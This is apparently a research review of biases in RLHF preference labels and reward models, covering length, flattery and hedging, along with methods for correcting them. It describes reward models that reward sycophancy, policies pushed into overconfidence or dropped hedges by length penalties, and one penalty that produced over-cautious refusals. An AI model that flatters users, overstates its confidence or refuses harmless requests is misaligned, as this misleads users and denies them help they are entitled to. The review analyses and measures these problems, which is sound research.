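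More basically, people often don't know why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Order may also have influenced the HelpSteer2 raters. They preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

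Wu tested raters' reasons by having fifty people on Prolific compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain each choice on a separate page. For four of each person's choices, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected. The raters failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One rater had picked a reasonable explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

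So a sensible reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice. The experiment doesn't show that the choices were arbitrary, because some explanations still matched the answer the rater had originally picked. Wu's raters also could no longer see the two answers side by side, whereas nearly all the HelpSteer2 reasons mention both answers and so probably have a firmer basis. A more informative test would give the same pairs to raters with and without guidelines and compare their choices instead of their explanations.

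Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people rate similar exchanges consistently. One participant in PRISM saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In 20% of the 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because PRISM's participants saw several models' answers at once, and a greeting may look better next to a bad answer than next to a good one.

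Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known figure comes from a different kind of judgement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to a chatbot was, from 0 to 100. According to the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper, removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. The appendix compares majority verdicts from small random samples of raters and gives a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 requests. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is almost 19%.

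The measure of consistency is also open to question. A rater counts as inconsistent if their scores vary a lot among requests on the same theme, relative to how much their scores vary overall. But Li and colleagues designed the requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who distinguishes a mild question about drugs from a dangerous one can therefore look inconsistent, while one who rates both as harmful looks consistent. This might partly explain why the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

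Pairs of requests with the same meaning provide clearer evidence. One rater gave 100 points to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On three such pairs, 71% of raters' scores stayed within 15 points, but 17% moved by more than 30. Raters are evidently sensitive to wording, at least when judging harm.

None of this shows whether a taste for long or flattering answers is a mistake. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass any consistency check. But unstable judgements can also contribute to a length bias, because a reward model trained on them still has to learn something. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF and swapped the labels of half the pairs at random, which removes all information about what raters preferred. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

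Stress might also change what raters prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that validate feelings immediately and offer practical suggestions later. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer. The overall preference then moves from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of 0.12. With a β of 0.1, the ideal policy would write the validating answer 77% of the time instead of 50%.

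Those numbers are only an illustration. The proposal is a hypothesis with five predictions and a plan for auditing models, and the paper acknowledges having no direct evidence from people who compare answers. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators. The most direct test would be to check whether raters' preferences drift as they see more distressing material, but that requires records of individual raters that companies don't publish.

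### What the preferred answer does for the reader

A longer answer may seem more reliable without being so. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). Each question's answer stayed the same, but the explanation varied. Some people saw a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words. Others saw a short one of 24 to 34 words, or just a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

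Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% is too small to show that explanations did harm. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a smaller study, had a similar result when 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

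These experiments show that readers' trust in long answers is often unearned. They measured confidence, not preference, so they don't prove that raters choose long answers because they trust them more. Most of the participants, like many raters, lacked the expertise to check the answers. A reader who knew the subject might get more from a long explanation. The models were also older ones that got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right.

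Length doesn't always have this effect, either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with warm and personalised chatbots, neither the length nor the readability of the answers predicted how persuasive they were. But personalising the answers added only 21 words, much less than the difference between Steyvers and colleagues' long and short explanations.

In the same experiments, people were less confident in the model's answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", as they should be if the hedge means something. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its answers. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers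 to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, however, because even when they could see that the model was probably wrong, they usually had no better answer.

Experiments on flattering advice show the clearest conflict between what people like and what helps them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Its flattering chatbot endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial models did.

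The table shows the estimated effect of a flattering reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author also varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

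People therefore gave higher ratings to advice that left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. In the messages Cheng and colleagues analysed, 75% of people who had read disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering advice.

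A letter is closer to real conduct than a rating, but participants wrote it as part of the experiment, and the researchers didn't measure whether those with real conflicts later apologised to anyone. The experiments also didn't include a neutral reply, so some of the difference could come from disapproval making people more apologetic. Making amends isn't always the right outcome, either. There was a consensus that the person in the imagined disputes was at fault, but some participants with real conflicts may have had little to apologise for.

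A warm, human-like tone did not significantly affect people's belief that they were right, their willingness to make amends or their ratings of the reply's quality, but endorsement of their behaviour did. This is good evidence against treating friendliness and agreement as one bias, because a developer could remove the harmful endorsement and keep the kind tone.

### Raters and users

Raters and users may be different kinds of people. In *PluriHarms*, traits such as education, political views and experience of online abuse explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the request explained 27%. Hiring raters with a different mix of these traits might therefore change the average rating less than expected. Individuals still differed, and safety models predicted the ratings significantly better after Li and colleagues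 adapted them to each person. The study covers only harm ratings, and people may vary more in how much detail or sympathy they want.

Raters' circumstances may matter more than their traits. A paid rater who compares two recipes won't cook either, so they may not notice that the longer one leaves out the oven temperature. Raters can also interpret the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If so, clarifying the question would help more than adding raters.

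People also look for different things depending on the subject. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that people trusted answers to factual and technical questions more when the answers named their sources, but largely ignored the sources when a question was subjective. A preference that raters learn on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

There is some evidence that users share two of these preferences. Arena's voters write their own prompts, and they still favour longer answers after style control. People who discussed their own conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' third experiment rated flattering replies higher, as did those who only imagined a dispute. So neither preference can be dismissed as a quirk of paid raters, though Arena's visitors may be testing chatbots more often than relying on them.

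Even if raters want exactly what users want, training on their average preference can serve many users badly. Suppose 57 out of 100 users always want the longer answer and 43 always want the shorter one. The labels look the same as if all 100 slightly preferred the longer answer. As in the Paris example, the ideal policy could then write the longer answer 94% of the time, so 43 users would get the answer they want only 6% of the time, even though nobody made a mistake.

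### Which preferences are errors?

A preference for familiar wording is mostly not a mistake for the person who has it. Clear, conventional prose is easier to read, and someone who asks for one joke loses nothing if a million other people hear the same one. The preference does harm only when a model gives everyone similar answers, or when someone asks for ten ideas and gets ten versions of one. Easy wording also isn't equally useful to everyone. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that, in real conversations about finance, the link between an answer's readability and requests for clarification depended on how the user's own prompt was worded. The study measured sentence and word characteristics, not familiarity, so it is only indirect evidence.

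Agreement is an error when the user is wrong and the answer affects what they do. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many liked the advice partly because they misjudged it. The evidence on praise is weaker, because these experiments tested approval of people's behaviour and not compliments on their work. A chatbot that praises a weak poem probably serves the writer badly if they then send it to a magazine, but it may not if they wanted encouragement to keep writing.

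There is little reason to call a preference for warmth or comfort an error. It becomes one if a rater lets a kind tone outweigh a factual mistake. It would also be one if strain changed what the rater would normally choose, but nobody has shown that this happens.

The preference for length is partly an error. Readers can reasonably want more detail, but they also tend to trust longer explanations more than they should. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) separates detail from length among confused students. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding in the student's next message, while every extra 100 words was associated with about 20% lower odds of understanding. Chatbots may write more when a student is more confused, so the extra words may not be the cause. In the finance conversations, length had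 no consistent link with difficulty. Raters are probably mistaken when they reward words that add nothing, and they may not notice those words when they are in a hurry.

Raters are wrong to penalise a hedge that reflects real uncertainty, because readers can use that information, but the penalty is fair if the model can answer the question reliably. Raters make the clearest error when confident wording keeps them from noticing false claims, since a rater asked to find mistakes presumably wanted to find them.

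Refusals differ because the reader's interests may conflict with other people's. A user who wants help harassing a neighbour is right that a refusal doesn't serve them, and a rater who marks it down is reporting that accurately. The developer may still have good reason to overrule the preference. When a model refuses a harmless request, the user's dislike of the refusal is sincere and justified. Nobody has measured a preference about silence, so there is none to judge right or wrong.

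## Can the biases be corrected after the labels are collected?

Developers who decide that a preference is a mistake can correct for it without discarding the labels. They can edit the preference pairs, correct the reward model trained on them, or change the prompt without retraining the chatbot. The simplest edit is to swap wrong labels, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals, but this requires knowing which labels are wrong. A single choice of a longer or more flattering response may look reasonable, and the bias appears only across thousands of pairs. Most corrections therefore change a whole dataset or model at once. Researchers have worked mainly on length, the easiest feature to count.

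### Changing the preference pairs

One method is to balance the pairs by length. The developer randomly drops pairs in which raters chose the longer answer until such pairs make up half of the data. If raters chose the longer answer in 570 of 1,000 pairs, the developer drops 140 of those 570.

Balancing the labels this way can remove more than the bias. Keeping only 430 of the 570 multiplies the odds in favour of the longer answer by 0.75 in every comparison, which lowers the log-odds by 0.28. Suppose length bias accounted for only 0.10 of the longer answers' lead in log-odds, and better content for the rest. After balancing, the effect of length at equal quality is 0.10 − 0.28 = −0.18, so the labels now favour the shorter of two equally good answers.

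Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the three datasets from their RLHF experiments. Lamparth and colleagues summarise the results in a survey of 30 works on correcting reward and preference biases.

| Dataset | Correlation of score with length, before and after | Accuracy lost by the reward model | Wins against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 8.9 points | training failed |
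| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 8.1 points | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 6.9 points | 44% |

Some loss of accuracy is not a bad sign, because a reward model without the raters' bias should predict their choices less well. But the balanced WebGPT model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little from those labels except length.

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs instead of dropping them. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had compared people and reward models on rewritten answers, used it to reduce the reward models' bias toward length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They found training pairs in which neither answer had one of these features, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and paired this rewrite with the original chosen answer, still labeled as chosen. They then trained the reward models further on these new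 pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Arena to keep the data from becoming too artificial.

The share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the majority of people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement dropped by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

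The increases occur because the answer with the feature is the rejected one in every new pair, so this training can only lower the weight the reward model gives that feature. That helps when the model gives a feature more weight than people do, but these models already gave flattery less weight than people did, and lists about the same. For sycophancy, a developer may want more disagreement with raters, so the average of 32.5% combines errors with what may be an improvement. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, not policies trained with them.

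*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* applies a similar method to length and uses the corrected reward to train a policy. The method uses two kinds of pairs: answers with similar content but different lengths, and answers of similar length but different content. The second kind gives the reward model something to learn besides "shorter is better". Lamparth and colleagues report that the policy had a 37% win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers and a statistical adjustment offsets the advantage of length. The win rate was 19% for a policy trained with the uncorrected reward, which also gave longer answers, and 17% for the starting model. The improvement is large, but it was measured on one small model and reported without a margin of error. The paper's separate check of the reward model used only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so it couldn't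 have revealed an overcorrection.

### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also leave the pairs alone and adjust the reward model's scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a smooth curve of average score against length and subtracts the curve's value from each answer's score. The reward model doesn't have to be retrained, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. On AlpacaEval, DPO with the corrected scores had a length-controlled win rate about 7 to 9.5 percentage points higher than DPO with the original scores. But the method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, so if longer answers are better on average, it removes that advantage too.

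Fitting a single curve to all prompts can also introduce a length bias. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to answers of 10 and 30 tokens to a factual question, and 3 points to essays of 400 and 600 tokens for another prompt. It has no preference for length within either prompt, but its scores rise with length across all four answers. A straight-line correction would subtract about 0.4 points per 100 tokens, which makes the shorter essay score about 0.8 points higher than the longer one. A policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the correction would bias it toward shorter essays.

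Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct the reward model from the inside. Before it gives a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collected these lists for correct solutions to school maths problems, each in a concise and a verbose version. They subtracted the average list for the concise solutions from the average for the verbose ones and scaled the result to a length of one. This gives a direction p that separates verbose answers from concise ones. The correction is

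h′ = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far an answer lies along that direction. When α is 1, the correction removes this component entirely, and the model scores what remains. The team found a direction for hedging in the same way, using answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

The five public reward models in the test all penalised this hedge. Adding it to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average, and they usually preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. After the correction, they preferred the hedged version on questions they got wrong and the direct version on questions they got right. This is better than a general preference for hedges because it reflects each model's own uncertainty.

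The right correction strength varies between models. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between the confidence label (low, medium or high) that a reward model scored highest and whether the model could identify the correct answer. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for a Llama-based one. The directions in the Llama-based model evidently contained useful information as well as bias.

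The method didn't work for sycophancy. Even on questions that the reward models could answer correctly without a suggestion, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Weakening this tendency also weakened agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. If labels reward agreement mainly when the user is right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in some data, a reward model may well represent agreement with right and wrong users in nearly the same way.

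Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections on the same five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the averages of the correlations' absolute values.

| | No correction | Direction removed | Curve subtracted |
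|---|---|---|---|
| Score and length, across all AlpacaEval prompts | 0.32 | – | 0.04 |
| Score and length, within an AlpacaEval prompt | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Score and length, within a maths problem | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Chosen maths answers that were correct | 62.1% | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| Reward models that chose better AlpacaEval answers | – | 4 (1 chose worse) | 2 (2 chose worse) |

Subtracting a curve nearly eliminated the correlation it targets but slightly increased the correlation that affects which answer wins. Removing a direction did better, although almost all of its gain in maths came from DeBERTa, an old reward model that started at 33%. Removing the direction also lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues consider any loss under five points acceptable, but five points is the gap between first and fifth place on that benchmark's leaderboard.

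### Rewards with visible parts

A single score hides what it rewards. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, build the reward from separate scores instead:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a language model's score for one behaviour, such as overstating certainty, and each w is a weight that the developer can change. The team used Claude to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its models into 329 behaviours to score. They used 89 of them in the experiments and estimated the weights from AI rankings of answers.

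A grader scores sycophancy by comparing the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The answer counts as sycophantic if its substance differs from that of the new answers, so agreeing with a user who is right need not be penalized. This avoids the difficulty Fein and colleagues had in separating good agreement from bad.

The estimated weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3, so the reward encouraged it despite the constitution's instruction to avoid it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers then applied increasingly large penalties to sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed collection, and fine-tuned the models on those answers. To test the models, they asked for ratings of the same text, with the user saying they either liked or disliked it. The difference between the two ratings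 shrank substantially in all three models, even on written arguments, though the training covered only poems and maths solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

The labels in this experiment came from AI models, so it doesn't show how well the method removes bias from human raters. The experiment also put fairly little optimization pressure on the grader. A policy that keeps writing new answers during reinforcement learning has many more chances to produce one that the grader scores wrongly, and Gaebler and colleagues leave that case open.

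### Overcorrection towards brevity

Some questions need long answers, so *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested two length corrections on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. The first was balancing, and the second was a reward model with two outputs, or heads. One head learns to follow length, and the developer then discards it and keeps the other, which learns to ignore length. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, both methods more than doubled the failure rate on these prompts and lowered accuracy overall.

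This result may not show harm, because any reward model that favors length less will fail more often on prompts where annotators chose the longer answer, even if the annotators were wrong. The trained policies are better evidence of harm. Bu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of a policy trained by ordinary RLHF. The ordinary policy's answers averaged 261 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model's.

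| Correction | Won | Lost | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pairs | 25% | 45% | 125 tokens |
| Two heads, length head discarded | 28% | 31% | 206 tokens |
| Two heads, weight on length set for each prompt | 37% | 28% | 228 tokens |

The balanced policy wrote much shorter answers than the model it started from and lost most of the decided comparisons. The third method, from Bu and colleagues, keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, so it can favour a short answer when asked for a capital city and a detailed one when asked for a lesson plan. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the order of the results is what one would expect if part of the raters' preference for length was justified.

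Newer reward models can also overcorrect for length. Fein and colleagues took maths problems with a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one averaging 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose each correct version over the wrong one equally often. DeBERTa chose the verbose version much more often than the concise one, which is the familiar length bias. Several recent models had the opposite bias and chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was verbose than when it was concise. Their developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity.

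Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the recent models, still gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27, so these models don't simply favor short answers. The penalty may apply mainly to padding, which is reasonable unless padding lowers the score more than a wrong result does. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the verbose versions, so some of them may also contain new mistakes.

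### When one bias replaces another

Removing a bias can also strengthen a different one. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. For each prompt the policy wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens, and the training algorithm (GRPO) reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward was

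r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, for 600 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.02.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
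| Average confidence the model states | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At λ = 8, the model also became less accurate on open questions, stated slightly more confidence, and was worse at indicating which answers to trust. The effects at λ = 4 were in the same direction but had only borderline statistical significance. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused these changes.

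Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the length penalty's effect on hedging. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway, so a policy penalized for length can drop its hedges without losing reward.

The experiment supports this explanation only weakly. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy on the open questions grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence during training, or whether the penalised models refused more questions. Accuracy at λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

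The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, cutting ten tokens adds 0.8 points, which would cancel a 69% preference for the longer version on the Bradley–Terry scale. Yet without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because of the 256-token limit, so the model had little length bias to correct. The experiment shows that a harsh penalty can do damage that a multiple-choice test misses. It is weaker evidence about a mild penalty on a model that is too wordy.

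It may also be hard to predict what other behavior a penalty will push the model toward. In an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a similar penalty with another reward model resulted in over-cautious refusals, which are nearly the opposite of overconfidence.

### Why tests on fixed data can't settle it

Researchers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved. An example shows why. Suppose a reward model adds 0.28 points for long answers and 0.28 for confident ones, and a correction removes the first bonus. On any fixed test set, length will no longer affect the score, and confidence will affect it as much as before. The effect on a policy still depends on the model that training starts from, here with β at 0.1:

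- Half of the first model's answers are confident, and confidence is unrelated to length. Training makes 94% of them confident with or without the correction, so the correction removes the length habit and changes nothing else.
- The second model writes long, hedged answers half of the time and short, confident ones the other half. Before the correction the two bonuses cancel out, and the shares stay at 50%. Afterwards the short, confident answers lead by 0.28 and rise to 94%. If confident answers are right half of the time and hedged ones 90% of the time, accuracy falls from 70% to 52%.

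In the second model, the length bias had been limiting the confidence bias. The general proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same and changes only the starting model. Depending on the starting model, the correction can succeed cleanly, succeed with a side effect, replace one bias with another, or overcorrect. Adding more test answers or knowing the true quality of each one doesn't help, because the answers that matter are the ones the trained policy will write.

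The proof shows that these outcomes are possible, not that they are common. Fixed tests are still useful for choosing a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of picking the best of many answers and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Correlations of this size are not enough to certify a particular correction.

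None of the 30 works in the survey provides enough evidence to certify success. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. One of the two is the direction method, which Lamparth helped to develop and which improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. Another twelve works report better answers but don't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen don't separately measure how the correction affects the quality of a policy's answers. This standard is demanding, and a correction that doesn't meet it may still have worked. For example, a method that produces shorter answers which judges prefer is probably useful, even if nobody has checked how it affects confidence.

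Lamparth and colleagues would accept evidence from the answers that people will actually see. They ask researchers to:

- use the reward with and without the correction to train policies or select answers, starting from at least two models of different origins;
- judge the quality of the results by a standard independent of the reward model;
- report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy at least, whichever of them the correction targets;
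- report how spread out the scores are before and after the correction;
- repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction if quality doesn't improve.

The spread of scores matters because a correction can halve every gap between scores without changing any rankings, and this has the same effect as doubling β. In the Paris example, the longer answer would then reach 80% instead of 94%. The policy would look less biased, but it would also have learned less about quality. Testing weaker versions of the correction shows whether it was too strong or removed something useful. Passing every test shows only that none of the measured features got worse.

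### Restoring variety with a prompt

None of these corrections helps someone using a finished chatbot. To address the loss of variety, Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt they call Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. A stricter version asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10. The idea is that a chatbot asked for one joke will most typically give the most typical joke, but its most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a spread of jokes.

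In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests and improved people's ratings by 25.7%. More capable models benefited more. Direct requests for the name of a US state produced California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest. With Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down, averaged over ten attempts, came close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text.

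The Olmo 3 models lost most of their variety during training, but a prompt may be able to restore it without changing the weights, because sharpening makes less typical answers rarer without deleting them. In the coffee example from earlier, an exponent of 5 cut the probability of the least typical joke from 0.20 to 0.01, but taking the fifth root of each joke's probability and rescaling recovers the original numbers. Real training is messier than this formula, and if a model could no longer write that joke at all, no prompt could bring it back.

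The results suggest that much of the variety survives and can be restored without retraining. Verbalized Sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity in Zhang and colleagues' test, but nobody has shown that a prompt can restore all of it. The states are also an easy case, since any large model can list all fifty, and estimating how common each one is takes less invention than writing fifty different stories.

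Some of the gain may come just from asking for several answers at once, because a model that has just written one joke is unlikely to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for probabilities as well worked better than asking only for a list, but their figure of 1.6 to 2.1 times is relative to direct requests. Quality also drops if the user asks for too many answers. The prompt's success also doesn't show that the loss came from raters rather than from example answers.

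An app should pick at random among the five answers, because always showing the most probable one would bring back much of the sameness. Testing the prompt on each published stage of Olmo 3 would show whether some kinds of training make variety harder to recover than others.
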